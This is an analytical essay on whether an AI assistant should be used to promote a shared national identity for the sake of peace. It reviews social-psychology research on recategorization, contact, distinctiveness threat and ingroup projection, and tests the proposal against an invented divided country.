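# Should advanced AI be allowed to reshape human group identities for the sake of peace?

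## The proposal to be judged and the ideas behind it

Group identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group, such as a nation, a faith or a party. Most people have several, and some sit inside others. An ethnic group is a subgroup of a nation, and the nation is an identity it shares with rival ethnic groups. For more than thirty years, some social psychologists have argued that hostility between two subgroups can fall when their members come to see each other as part of the wider group, a shift they call recategorization. States have long tried to achieve something similar with schoolbooks, flags and national holidays. AI assistants, the conversational programs that many people now use to answer questions and draft text, offer another way to do this, since a company can instruct an assistant to talk about "us" in a particular way in every conversation.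 Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, have already given a chatbot such instructions in an experiment on white Americans' views of Latin American immigrants.

The proposal to be judged is that someone should do this deliberately, across a whole population, for the sake of peace. "Hostility" covers dislike, discrimination and violence toward another group, which are less closely linked than one might expect. *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, by Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, cites a pooled analysis of many studies in which white Americans' racial prejudice correlated only modestly (r = 0.32) with their discrimination against Black people. An assistant could therefore get people to speak more warmly about their neighbors while they went on treating those neighbors much as before.

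### Why people favor their own group

An obvious explanation for hostility between groups is that they want the same things and cannot all have them. Muzafer Sherif, a social psychologist who had groups of boys compete at a holiday camp, built on this idea a theory that opposed interests lead to conflict, and that goals groups can only reach together lead to cooperation. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accepted the theory but thought it did not explain why groups can be biased against each other even when they have nothing to fight over.

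Their evidence came from what they called minimal groups. Experimenters split people into two groups at random but told them the split reflected a trivial difference in performance. Each person then divided money between other participants, knowing only their code numbers and which group they were in. Nobody could pay themselves. The groups had no history, no contact and no conflict of interest, yet people still favored their own. They also cared about fairness, but when they favored their own group, they would accept a smaller sum for it if that left the other group further behind. Michael Billig and Tajfel got the same result in 1973 after telling people that the assignment was random.

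Critics replied that the participants were only doing what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel answered that this doesn't explain why a bare hint about groups prompts competition so much more easily than cooperation. The participants could instead have worked together to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters.

Tajfel and Turner explain this with social identity theory. They argue that part of a person's self-image comes from the social categories they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, and they judge a group's worth by comparing it with other groups, so they try to put their own group ahead on whatever measure is available, which in the experiments was only money. Psychologists have largely dropped the idea that favorable comparisons raise a person's self-esteem, for lack of evidence. Strong attachment to a group also does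 not automatically lead to bias against others, since competitive settings bring the bias out and cooperative ones reduce it. The basic finding, that merely dividing people into groups is enough to start favoritism, has held up better.

The theory explains why people readily take sides, for example by giving a stranger slightly less money. Burning down a shop is far more serious, and in real conflicts, disputes over land, jobs and political office usually explain much of the escalation. This matters for the proposal because an assistant can influence how readily people take sides but can't give them land, jobs or office.

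John Turner and others later developed self-categorization theory, which describes when people think of themselves as group members. The same person can think in terms of "I" at one moment, "we southerners" at another and "we humans" at a third. How they see themselves depends partly on their habits, motives and past experience, and partly on who else is around. Two people from rival regions may feel like opposites at home but like compatriots when they meet in a foreign airport, because their differences look small beside the differences between them and everyone else there.

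Conflict, by contrast, makes group membership matter more. Tajfel and Turner describe a scale that runs from dealings between old friends, which group membership hardly affects, to dealings between soldiers in a battle, which it almost entirely determines. The more intense the conflict, the closer people move to the soldiers' end. The boys in Sherif's experiment had made friends before he divided them, but those friendships broke up easily once he put the friends on opposing sides.

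### Moving the boundary

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio built the common ingroup identity model on these two theories. An ingroup is the group a person counts as "us". In their model, people favor members of their ingroup, but who counts as a member depends on the category they are using, which can change. If members of two groups start to use a wider category that includes both, the former outsiders become insiders and should receive the favoritism people ordinarily show their own group.

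Much of the model's appeal is that it doesn't require people to become impartial. It keeps the bias toward one's own group, which seems very hard to remove, and changes who benefits from it. This is also a reason for some unease, because a wider "us" still excludes some people. A nation at peace within itself could still favor its own citizens over its neighbors.

According to Dovidio and colleagues, a wider identity can come from drawing attention to a membership people already share (a school, a company, a country) or from giving the groups a common goal or fate. Gaertner and coauthors used the model to reinterpret the older idea that contact between groups reduces prejudice under the right conditions. They argue that cooperation helps partly because people who work together begin to think of themselves as one group.

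Recategorization comes in two forms, and people often confuse a third approach with them. An experiment by Dovidio and colleagues has an example of each. White students at Colgate University, in New York State, watched a Black student answer a question about how he saw himself, and the experimenters varied his answer.

In a one-group identity, the wider group replaces the old ones, as in "I see myself primarily as a Colgate student." In a dual identity, a person keeps the old group and adds the wider one, as in "I see myself primarily as a Black Colgate student." In what psychologists call decategorization, people set groups aside and see individuals, as in "I see myself primarily as a unique individual."

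Decategorization and one-group identity can both narrow the gap between "us" and "them". In an early experiment by Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues, treating everyone as separate individuals made people like their former ingroup less, while merging the groups made them like the former outsiders more. Another weakness of decategorization is that a person can warm to the one outsider they have met but see them as an exception, and think of the rest of the group as before. Prati, Crisp and Rubini call this subtyping in *40 Years of Multiple Social Categorization*.

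The choice between one-group and dual identity is more political. The model includes dual identity because many people do not want to give up the group they have, especially strong identifiers, people whose subgroup is central to who they are. Dovidio, Gaertner and Kafati (2000), in *Group identity and intergroup relations*, argue that a dual identity can bring the benefits of a shared one without asking groups to give up ethnic and racial identities they value. In the American research they review, majority members tended to prefer the one-group form and minority members the dual form. Dovidio and colleagues liken the first to assimilation and the second to multiculturalism. The preferences differ because when a majority and a minority merge, the resulting group usually resembles the majority.

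### An invented case

The following case is invented, and it will serve as the test for each judgment about the proposal.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 7 million belong to the majority group and 3 million to the minority. There has been communal violence, meaning that members of each group have attacked members of the other because of their group. Most citizens use the same AI assistant, and the government asks the company that makes it to have the assistant favor the shared national identity. One user asks the assistant what to make of last night's attack on a market, another wants help with an essay on the country's founding, and a third is drafting a wedding speech. In each conversation, the assistant could describe the country's citizens as two peoples or as one, and the government's request would have it lean toward describing them as one.

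The company could comply in three ways:

- Undisclosed: the company changes the assistant and tells no users.
- Disclosed with opt-out: the company announces the change, explains it and provides a setting that turns it off. The change applies to everyone who leaves the setting alone.
- Opt-in: the assistant behaves as before unless a user switches the change on.

The versions differ in honesty and in whom they reach. The undisclosed version reaches every user. The opt-out version loses users who object strongly enough to find the setting, and many of them are probably people who identify strongly with their group. The opt-in version reaches only people who volunteer to feel closer to the other group, and they are probably not the ones attacking markets.

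The request also does not specify whether the identity should be one-group or dual, and officials drawn mostly from the majority might not notice that there was a choice to make.

### What "favor" could mean

The word "favor" is even vaguer. An assistant that favors the national identity could be changing any of four things: which identity is on a person's mind, where the group's boundary lies, what membership is taken to require, or how much the identity matters. The difference matters morally because some of these are value changes, meaning changes in what a person cares about rather than in their factual beliefs.

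The mildest change is in which identity is on a person's mind. Sellers, Smith and colleagues call this salience in their 1998 model of African American racial identity, and say it varies with the situation. Being the only Black customer in a restaurant may bring race to mind for one person and not for another, whereas sitting in a Ku Klux Klan meeting would bring it to mind for nearly any Black American. If the assistant mentions the national holiday while helping to plan a street party, it raises the salience of the nation. That alone is not a value change, because the user still cares about the same things. The distinction is less clear with repetition, though. Sellers and colleagues hold that the stable parts of an identity can shift gradually under the cumulative influence of a person's surroundings, and an assistant consulted ten times a day is part of those surroundings.

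The assistant could also try to change where users draw the group boundary. Appiah (2001) observes in *The State and the Shaping of Identity* that a social identity needs a label and rough agreement about whom the label fits. Suppose many in the majority think that minority families who crossed the border three generations ago are not really nationals. The assistant might explain that the law has counted them as citizens all along. A user who accepts this has changed a belief, but may care no more about those families than before. In the model, peace follows only if favoritism moves with the boundary. If the user comes to care about minority families as he does about his own, his values have changed too. So a boundary shift can change only factual beliefs, but then there is little reason to expect it to stop any violence.

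Members of a group often disagree about what membership requires. *Identity as a Variable* (Abdelal, Herrera and colleagues, 2006) calls this the content of an identity, and includes in it the group's norms, its purposes, its comparisons with other groups and its ways of understanding the world. It treats the amount of disagreement about that content as something to measure in its own right. For example, members of the majority may disagree about whether loyalty requires them to avenge an attack. If most of them think it does not, the assistant could report that as information, but if it leads the user to believe that a decent member of the group does not take revenge, it has changed a value. On Appiah's account, such norms have force because people feel that they ought to do certain things *as* members, such as helping a fellow member who is otherwise a stranger.

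The last possibility is a change in how much an identity matters to a person, which Sellers and colleagues call centrality. Centrality is fairly stable across situations and reflects how a person ranks her identities, so one Black woman may define herself more by gender and another more by race. It can also change independently of an identity's content. Sellers and colleagues point out that someone may believe Black Americans should enter the mainstream and still regard being Black as very important. Of the four possibilities, a change in centrality is the clearest case of a value change. Appiah describes a plan of life as a set of organizing aims into which people fit their daily choices, and argues that identities do much to shape it. If the assistant makes belonging to the minority matter less to a woman who has built her life around its language and festivals, it has changed what she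 lives for. She would have to make this change to adopt a one-group identity, but not necessarily to adopt a dual identity.

Appiah calls political efforts to intervene in how citizens form their identities "soul-making". McPherson and Shelby (2004), in *Blackness and Blood*, read him as giving the state a substantial role in it. But soul-making in Appiah's sense aims to improve the citizen's own chances of living a good life, while the government in the invented case wants fewer people killed. The woman with the festivals may be asked to change mainly for the benefit of others.

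Anyone judging the request must first ask whether a shared identity would reduce hostility in such a country or provoke it, what happened when states tried to remake identities by older means, how far an AI system can shift them, and whether a method that leaves identities alone would work as well. If the answers favor the proposal, the remaining questions are whether the influence manipulates people, who could authorize it, what objective the system should have, and how to test and stop it.

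## Predicting when a shared identity will lower hostility

The best-known evidence that rival groups can make peace comes from a 1954 summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys there, aged about eleven and strangers to each other, and kept them in two separate groups. The groups named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers and developed their own habits. Then the staff announced a tournament, with medals and pocketknives for the winners and nothing for the losers. Within days the two groups were trading insults, burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

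Sherif first tried only bringing the groups together for meals and films, and they threw food at each other. He had more success with problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and everyone had to search for the fault. A truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start, so boys from both groups pulled it with the rope they had used for tug-of-war. By the end, the share of the Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles had risen from about 6% to 36%, and the share of the Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers had risen from about 8% to 23%.

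The boys at Robbers Cave got water and dinner by cooperating, and any sense of being one group developed through that cooperation, without anyone persuading them to feel it. The study also covered only one camp, had no comparison group, and was run by adults who knew what they hoped to see.

The year before, Sherif had run a camp at Middle Grove, in upstate New York, with a different result. The boys spent their first days together and made friends before the staff divided them. According to Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018), the staff then secretly damaged the boys' belongings so that each group would blame the other. The boys talked it over, decided that neither group had done it and began to suspect the adults. Sherif abandoned the study. Early friendship does not always protect people from later division, since the friends at his first camp, in 1949, did turn on each other, and three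 camps are too few to explain the difference.

### From merged teams to a football stadium

At Robbers Cave the boys had a practical reason to get along, so the camp can't show whether a sense of being one group reduces hostility by itself. Laboratory experiments can separate these influences more cleanly. Gaertner and his colleagues found that merging two groups made people like the former outsiders more.

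Dovidio and colleagues then tested whether people would act on the new feeling. They told students they were "overestimators" or "underestimators", supposedly two personality types, and had them work in separate groups. They led some students to think of everyone as one group and reinforced the division for the rest. Each student later heard a recording of a woman who had fallen ill and couldn't finish a project. The student could then offer to put up posters for her.

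Students who still thought in terms of two groups offered to put up an average of 4.83 posters for a member of their own group and 2.25 for an outsider. Students who had come to think of one group offered 3.08 for the former insider and 3.92 for the former outsider. The bias disappeared, but the insider lost about as much as the outsider gained, so the average of the two offers hardly changed (3.54 posters with two groups, 3.50 with one). At least in this experiment, a shared identity spread help more evenly without making people more generous. In the invented country, some members of the majority would probably notice that their own people were getting less help.

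Other experiments did find more cooperation overall. In a 1984 study by Kramer and Brewer, people who thought of themselves as residents of the same city conserved more of a dwindling shared resource than people who thought of themselves as students or non-students. Wit and Kerr (2002) described six participants to one another as one group of six, two groups of three, or six individuals. Participants gave the most to a common fund when they thought of themselves as one group, and the least when they thought of themselves as two.

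A new shared identity can override even racial bias, which might seem harder to override than bias based on a made-up personality type. Jay Van Bavel and William Cunningham (2009) assigned people to a newly invented team with both Black and White members and had them learn who was on it. Within minutes, people favored their teammates whatever their race on a test of quick, automatic reactions, whereas people without a team showed the familiar racial bias. However, the teams had no history, and no one had lost a relative to the other team.

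The stadium experiment that Dovidio and colleagues describe used a loyalty that people already had. Before a football game between the University of Delaware and Westchester State University, Black and White interviewers wearing one university's hat or the other's asked fans for an interview about food preferences. White fans agreed 59% of the time when a Black interviewer wore their own university's hat and 36% of the time when the interviewer wore the rival's. With White interviewers, the hat made no significant difference (44% and 37%). The researchers approached too few Black fans to draw conclusions about them.

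The hat had a large effect, but the favor was very small, and the fans were on their way to a game that made the universities matter more than usual. Most of the evidence in this line of work comes from majority members, because Dovidio and colleagues were interested in who would help minorities. It is a much weaker guide to how the 3 million minority citizens in the invented case would respond.

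### Appeals to the nation

The government in the invented case wants to use the nation, which is a bigger and vaguer group than a football crowd. Levendusky (2018), in *Americans, not partisans*, tested whether a stronger sense of American identity makes Democrats and Republicans dislike each other less. Those who had first thought about being American rated the other party about 5 degrees warmer on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel toward a group. Republicans also warmed to President Obama by a similar amount, but Democrats did not, which suggests that patriotism didn't simply make everyone like everything more.

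Levendusky ran two more experiments, and the effects were smaller in both. One simply asked people to describe why they were proud to be American. After his original experiment, people also had more good things to say about the other party, but no fewer bad things.

Levendusky also looked for the effect outside an experiment. In the summer of 2008, about 6,000 people were interviewed for an election survey on randomly chosen days, some of them close to US Independence Day. People interviewed close to the holiday disliked the other party's presidential candidate less, by 1.72 to 3.63 points out of 100 depending on how he defined "close". If that is right, ordinary national celebrations do a little of what the government is asking the assistant to do.

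Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels (2020), in *No Additional Evidence that Proximity to the July 4th Holiday Affects Affective Polarization*, looked for the same effect in 2019. They followed 363 Americans through nine rounds of a survey from May to September and found that participants' willingness to be friends with people from the other side did not change around the holiday.

Their study is inconclusive. By their own calculation, it had an 84% chance of detecting an effect as large as Levendusky's largest, but only a 29% chance of detecting one as small as his smallest. Those figures assume the usual statistical threshold, and the chances were lower under the stricter one they chose in advance. They also asked about friendship with ordinary people, while Levendusky had asked about candidates. But their explanation of what might have changed between the two years is worth taking seriously. In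 2008 both presidential candidates talked about working across party lines. In 2019 Donald Trump marked the holiday with a military-style parade that many Americans found divisive, so the flag may have reminded some people of what they shared and others of what they were fighting about.

A case closer to the invented country comes from India, where violence between the Hindu majority and the Muslim minority has a long history. In a survey experiment by Charnysh, Lucas and Singh (2015), Hindus behaved more generously toward Muslims when the researchers had reminded them of their Indian identity. This is encouraging given that history, but the researchers measured a choice made inside a survey, shortly after the reminder.

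In *#No2Sectarianism*, Siegel and Badaan (2020) studied 957 Twitter users, most of them in the Gulf states, who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. Using an account in the name of Mohammed Ahmed, they replied to some users with a criticism that mentioned no identity. They replied to others with one that appealed to a shared Arab identity or a shared Muslim identity, with or without an endorsement from prominent leaders. A control group got no reply.

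Only the appeal to Muslim identity with an endorsement worked consistently. On the first day, it cut the share of a user's tweets that contained anti-Shia slurs by about 14 percentage points compared with the control group. The reduction was still about 12 points in the last measurement period, which ended a month after the reply. Appeals to Arab identity had no detectable effect, with or without an endorsement. The appeal to Muslim identity without an endorsement also had no detectable effect, apart from a possible dip in the first week.

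This is among the most useful studies for the proposal because it measured actual hostile speech and the effect lasted for weeks. But it also weakens the case for the government's version of the proposal, since the wider identity that worked was the religious one. In a separate survey of 500 people in Lebanon, the endorsed religious appeal again made people rate sectarian tweets less favorably, while an unendorsed appeal to national identity made ratings slightly more favorable. Siegel and Badaan suggest that religious leaders help by showing people what their own community considers acceptable, which would not require changing whom people see as part of their group.

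In Yemen, Syria and Iraq, which were at war or close to it, the endorsed message had no statistically significant effect in the first two weeks. But only 183 of the study's users were in those countries, and the estimated reductions there were about as large as in the full sample. Siegel and Badaan reasonably suggest that a rebuke on Twitter can't do much where people are living with sectarian violence, but the sample is too small to tell whether the message failed in war zones or worked just as well there.

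### Stricter tests

Much of the evidence so far comes from small or older studies, which are likely to exaggerate effects because journals tend to publish positive results and researchers who measure several outcomes can emphasize the one that came out best. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly post what they will measure before they run the study, partly addresses this.

The largest body of preregistered field evidence concerns intergroup contact programs, in which members of different groups meet. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) collected 41 such experiments with 39,623 participants in 23 countries and counted only the main outcomes that researchers had named in advance. Contact improved attitudes and behavior toward the other group by 0.08 standard deviations on average, and by 0.13 when it was part of a larger package, such as job training.

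Earlier reviews reported much larger effects. One from 2006 covered 515 studies, many of them not experiments, and put the average effect at 0.43 SD. A 2019 review of 27 experiments found 0.39, and a 2024 review of 44 papers found 0.22. In the 2019 review, the three experiments with analysis plans registered in advance averaged only 0.016. The estimates have shrunk as methods have become stricter. Most of the experiments on shared identity have not yet been repeated with stricter methods, and their estimates would probably shrink too if they were.

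Lowe translates 0.08 SD into a yes-or-no outcome that rises from 50% to 54%. An effect of that size could still matter. If half of the 7 million majority adults in the invented country would hire a minority applicant, and the assistant raised that share to 54%, 280,000 more people would be willing to hire one. But it might do nothing about the few hundred people who are prepared to attack a market, since the average can rise even if their attitudes stay the same.

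A small average effect can combine clear effects on some behaviors with none on others, as in one experiment from Lowe's review. Salma Mousa (2020) organized amateur football leagues in northern Iraq for Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. She randomly assigned some teams to take on Muslim players and others to take on more Christians. Afterwards, Christians with Muslim teammates behaved differently in football and among people they knew from it. They were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season, to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event.

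Lowe also finds, across experiments, that contact improves how people treat the individuals they met more than how they view those individuals' group.

Contact experiments are relevant to recategorization because a mixed team gives its members a small shared identity. They wear the same shirt and win or lose together, which is close to what Sherif arranged with the truck. If a season of that produces only modest changes, we shouldn't expect a few sentences about the nation from an assistant to do more. However, the experiments don't test recategorization directly, because the players also learn facts about each other, make friends, and may come to think that their own community tolerates such friendships. Few trials check whether anyone began to think of the two groups as one. Without that check, we can't tell whether a shared identity caused a trial's success, or whether one formed at all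 in a trial that failed.

The model could also explain why the effects spread so poorly. If the new "us" is the team, favoritism should extend only to teammates, roughly as it did in Iraq. A national identity covers every member of the minority, so in principle it should avoid this problem. But a nation is a much weaker bond than a team, and most of its members never meet.

Direct tests of messages have become stricter too. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) collected 252 ideas from academics and activists and tested the 25 most promising against each other on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant saw one treatment online, and all answered the same questions afterward.

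Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced dislike of the other party. The average reduction was 5.0 points out of 100, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and the largest was 10.5 points. Texts about a shared American identity and about an "exhausted majority" tired of polarization were among the most effective. The study was preregistered and had a large sample, so it is strong evidence that a shared identity can make people like their opponents more, at least among American partisans in the few minutes after they read about it.

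The results for violence are much less encouraging. Only five of the 25 treatments reduced support for partisan violence, and by 2.8 points at most. Support was already low, at about 11 out of 100, so there was less room to improve. But the treatments that reduced dislike most were mostly not the ones that reduced support for violence most. On violence, the text on national identity ranked ninth, even though it described rejecting violence as part of being American, and the text on the exhausted majority ranked 22nd. The most effective treatments corrected people's exaggerated beliefs about the other side or showed political leaders endorsing democratic rules. A government that wants to reduce killing could therefore choose the wrong message if it judges messages by their effect on dislike.

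Even the effects on dislike don't last. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found that they reduced dislike by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, an effect that faded within two weeks. Two large experiments in the same paper then tested whether several treatments in one sitting would produce a larger change, and whether later boosters would make it last. Neither helped much.

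*Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (Olson, 2025) reports that researchers conclude lasting change probably requires different behavior from politicians and different incentives. They still regard real dialogue as the most effective tool, but one that is difficult to scale. An AI assistant can hold any number of conversations, which is an obvious argument for the proposal. But talking to a machine about the other group may not have the same effect as talking to a member of it.

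### What success seems to depend on

The studies' results differ enough that the details of a case must matter a great deal. Researchers have tested some of the conditions that seem to help a shared identity lower hostility, but others are still conjectures.

It helps if the groups are cooperating, which is the best-tested condition. In an Indian cricket league that Lowe ran, men from different castes became friends more readily as teammates than as opponents. Lowe also finds that when experimenters randomly vary one of the conditions that the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 (common goals, cooperation, equal status and support from authorities), contact tends to work better when the condition is met. Yet in-person programs that met all four conditions did no better than the rest, so meeting them doesn't guarantee a large effect. An AI assistant could describe goals that the two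 groups share, but it can't make them depend on each other for something they need, such as water.

Who makes the appeal and which identity they invoke also matter. Siegel and Badaan tested both, but in only one field experiment and one survey, with one pair of sects. Their result suggests that the government should not assume the nation is the right wider group. If both groups in the invented country share a religion, a joint statement from respected clerics might reduce hostility more than appeals to citizenship, but it would leave out citizens of other faiths.

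The government's plan depends heavily on repetition, because otherwise the effect will be gone in two weeks. Holliday and colleagues tested a form of repetition, using boosters, and found little benefit. Years of daily contact with an assistant are different from boosters and might work by slowly changing what people take for granted, but this is still conjecture.

A shared identity may also lower hostility only if both groups understand it in roughly the same way. Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels raise this as a possible reason why the Independence Day effect did not reappear, citing research in which Democrats and Republicans had different ideas of what being American means. In the invented case, the majority might remember the country's founding as a liberation and the minority might remember it as a conquest. If the assistant then helps the user with the essay on the founding by dwelling on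 it as a shared achievement, it will probably please only the majority.

Timing may also matter, since a shared identity is presumably easier to build before people begin to fear each other. The boys at Middle Grove fit that idea, though the boys in 1949 do not. Mousa's league shows that some change is possible even after terrible violence. Apart from the 183 Twitter users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, almost none of the evidence comes from people who were in danger at the time, whereas in the invented country a market was attacked last night.

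The evidence conflicts most about people who identify strongly with their group, who may also be the most likely to fight. In Levendusky's experiments, the reminder of American identity worked equally well on strong and weak partisans. But Dovidio and colleagues cite several studies in which stressing what two groups have in common made people want to reassert the difference, especially those who cared most about their own group. Both findings may be right, because Levendusky did not ask Democrats to give up their party identity.

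## Predicting when it will raise hostility or silence complaints

The urge to reassert group differences can make people more biased, even when the groups have little to fight over. Hornsey and Hogg (2000), in *Subgroup Relations*, gave 178 humanities and math-science students a decision-making task and varied whether they were thinking of their subject area, their university, both or neither. The students favored their own side most when thinking only of the university, the condition closest to a one-group identity, and least when thinking of both. A second experiment, with 135 students, produced the same pattern.

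The usual explanation is distinctiveness threat, the feeling that one's group is losing what sets it apart. Stone and Crisp (2007) lay out the reasoning in *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation in Common Ingroup Contexts*, building on social identity theory. A group can give its members self-worth and a sense of how to behave only if it differs from other groups in ways they value, and a message that everyone is one people blurs that difference. People who hardly care about the group lose little and may happily take on the wider identity, but strong identifiers lose a lot, and the easiest way for them to restore the difference is to rate their old group above the other one.

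Jetten, Spears and Manstead (2001) tested part of this reasoning with a bogus task whose results made two groups look either clearly different or much alike. Strong and weak identifiers were about equally biased when the groups looked different, but strong identifiers drew sharper contrasts than weak identifiers when the groups looked alike.

In three experiments reported in *Recategorization and subgroup identification*, Crisp, Stone and Hall (2006) found that only people who identified strongly with their subgroup became more biased after recategorization. The increase appeared both in what participants said openly and on implicit measures, which pick up attitudes indirectly. In a fourth experiment, again with university students, the researchers kept the subgroups in view inside the wider group. This prevented the increase among strong identifiers and produced the lowest bias overall.

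The threat may not depend on tactless wording. In one of their studies, Stone and Crisp had 85 British students read about an "inescapable merging of Britain into a 'United States of Europe'", in which the British should drop their outdated ideas of being special. That text seems provocative, but Crisp and colleagues had already found that it had the same effects as a bare label for the wider category. If that holds more generally, an assistant that never lectures anyone, and only writes "we" where it used to write "the two communities", could still set off the threat.

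After reading the text, students who identified more strongly as British showed a stronger preference for British over French colleagues and team leaders (β = 0.43), while those who identified more strongly as European showed a weaker one (β = −0.39). β is the difference in bias, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in one identification when the other is held constant. The strong British identifiers rated British colleagues higher but did not rate French ones lower, so this result doesn't show hostility toward the French.

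In two later studies by Stone and Crisp, people who identified more strongly as British showed more bias whether or not the researchers brought up Europe, so that correlation can't by itself show that the message did harm. Bias rose in the experiments by Crisp and colleagues, which is better evidence of harm. People who identified more strongly as European showed less bias only when the researchers brought up Europe. An appeal to a wider identity may therefore work mainly on people who already hold it.

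In a French doctoral thesis, *Préserver la distinctivité pour améliorer les relations intergroupes par la recatégorisation*, Parant (2014) found the same threat in invented and national groups. Offering people additional categories reduced the threat and the bias that came with it. In the invented country, the assistant might talk about regions, trades and football clubs as well as the nation, so that people can identify with more than their nationality.

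Hornsey and Hogg also noticed that people whose group lies wholly inside the wider one were more sensitive to how the wider group was portrayed than people whose group extends beyond it. So if the minority has many relatives across the border, the majority may react more strongly to the assistant's wording, since its whole group lives inside the nation.

### When the majority takes itself as the model

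Even people who welcome the wider identity can use it against each other. Members of the majority, if asked to describe a typical citizen, will probably describe someone who speaks their language and celebrates their holidays. Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus (2007), in *Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict*, call this ingroup projection, which means treating what is distinctive about one's own group as typical of the wider one.

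It does harm because people judge each subgroup by the standards of the wider group. While the majority regards the minority as a separate people, it may find minority customs odd but doesn't see them as breaking a rule. Once everyone is a national, the same customs can look like a failure to be a proper national. Wenzel and colleagues add that people tend to see the more typical subgroup as entitled to more of the benefits of membership. In the invented country, those could be land, jobs and public office.

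Researchers have measured projection in several ways. In one study, business and psychology students rated business students, psychology students and students in general on 24 traits. Each group saw itself as closer to the typical student than the other group thought it was. In a survey after reunification, East and West Germans agreed that West Germans were the more typical Germans, but West Germans thought the difference was larger.

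In one experiment, Germans compared themselves with either Italians or the British. Those who compared themselves with Italians saw Germans as more orderly and punctual, while those who compared themselves with the British saw Germans as more easygoing and companionable. Their picture of Europeans in general shifted the same way, toward whichever traits distinguished Germans in that comparison.

In most of the studies by Wenzel and colleagues, people who saw their own group as more typical had less favorable attitudes toward the other group, and the pooled effect was moderate. This is a correlation, and people who already dislike a group may be quicker to call it untypical. Wenzel and colleagues also do not claim that projection leads people to mistreat anyone.

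Minorities sometimes share the majority's view of who best represents the larger group. Wenzel and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Devos and Banaji that used an implicit measure of how strongly people associate ethnic groups with being American. White Americans associated being American more strongly with their own group than with Black or Asian Americans. Black Americans associated it at least as strongly with their own group as with White Americans. But Asian Americans, like White Americans, associated it most strongly with White Americans.

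According to the model, two groups that agree on which of them is more typical also tend to accept the resulting difference in status as legitimate, so they won't fight over it. A government could easily mistake the absence of conflict for reconciliation.

### Whether a dual identity is the answer

A dual identity is the obvious remedy for distinctiveness threat, since nobody has to give anything up, but it may not prevent projection. Wenzel and colleagues expect projection to be strongest among people who identify with both the subgroup and the wider group. Such people care about the nation enough to use it as a standard, and about their own group enough to want that standard to resemble it. If this view is right, the most promising form of the proposal might be the one that starts arguments about whose country it is.

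The experiments with students support the dual identity, but students have little at stake in which subject is more typical of a university. In *Dual identities in intergroup contact*, Gonzalez and Brown varied the size and status of groups that worked together on a task. They compared decategorization, one-group identity and dual identity by having participants allocate symbolic rewards to people they had met and to strangers. In the first experiment, with 129 participants, all three approaches limited bias toward people the participants had met, and the two that used a wider identity also limited it toward strangers.

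The second experiment, with 156 participants, varied the groups' size and status. Again, all three approaches limited bias toward people in the room. Toward strangers, only the dual identity limited bias among members of minority groups, and none of them did among members of majority groups. This is discouraging for the invented country, because most minority citizens are strangers to any given majority user, and bias among the 7 million majority adults can do the most damage to the minority.

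A dual identity failed more plainly in a study of age bias, in which psychologists asked 724 American students to evaluate a hypothetical job applicant. The dual identity didn't improve their evaluations of an older applicant, but it worsened their evaluations of a younger one, especially among students with little age bias to begin with. Any narrowing of the gap came from students rating their own age group lower, much as the merged teams in the poster experiment helped their former insiders less. The result may not carry over to ethnic groups, since age groups aren't at war and everyone hopes to join the older one eventually, but it shows that a dual identity can do harm.

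The two sides may also need different forms of shared identity. In *Little “We’s”*, Guerra, Waldzus and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment in which White and ethnic minority children met under either a one-group or a dual identity. They report that common identities improve behavior differently for the two groups. An earlier Portuguese study, which Dovidio (2010) described in a lecture, *Social Harmony versus Social Change*, was more encouraging about how long such effects last. Among fourth graders, recategorization was linked to better evaluations of the children present, and then of the other group as a whole. These evaluations still predicted how the children rated that group three weeks later. But these children met in person, which an assistant can't arrange.

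Wenzel and colleagues suggest changing how people see the wider group instead. If people think of the nation as made up of several kinds of people, with no typical citizen, no group can claim to be the model. The assistant would describe the country's founding as something the two groups remember differently, and would avoid talking about the national dish or the national character. This seems to me the most promising version of the request, but it is more ambitious than it sounds because the assistant would be promoting a particular theory of the nation, which many in the majority might reject.

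Officials may not want it either, because the majority usually prefers a one-group identity. *Commonality and the complexity of “we”* (Dovidio, Gaertner and Saguy, 2009) links that preference to majority members' desire to preserve a system that benefits them. Minority members, by contrast, want to improve their position.

### Calm without fairness

The second harm, silencing complaints, can happen even if the effort to build a shared identity succeeds. A shared identity could make the minority like the majority more, expect better treatment from it, and stop pressing for that treatment, while the majority treats the minority no better than before.

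Tamar Saguy, Nicole Tausch, John Dovidio and Felicia Pratto tested this in *The Irony of Harmony* (2009). In their first study, they assigned students to groups of three and paired the groups. One group in each pair had the power to divide ten course credits between the two. Before it did so, the researchers had the groups talk, focusing either on what they had in common or on how they differed.

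Dovidio's lecture reports that, in the group without power, the common-ground conversation improved attitudes toward the powerful group (b = 0.76, where b is the estimated difference the conversation made), reduced attention to the inequality between the groups (b = −0.87), and led people to expect more generosity (b = 0.67). Once the researchers accounted for the changes in attitudes and attention, the conversation had no further effect on expectations (b = −0.01). This fits the idea that people expected more because they felt warmer toward the powerful group and paid less attention to who held the credits.

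The powerful group did not meet this expectation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Irony of Harmony*, a summary of the research, it discriminated against the other group whichever conversation they had had. The common-ground conversation warmed both groups' attitudes and changed what the less powerful group expected, but it did not change how the powerful group treated them.

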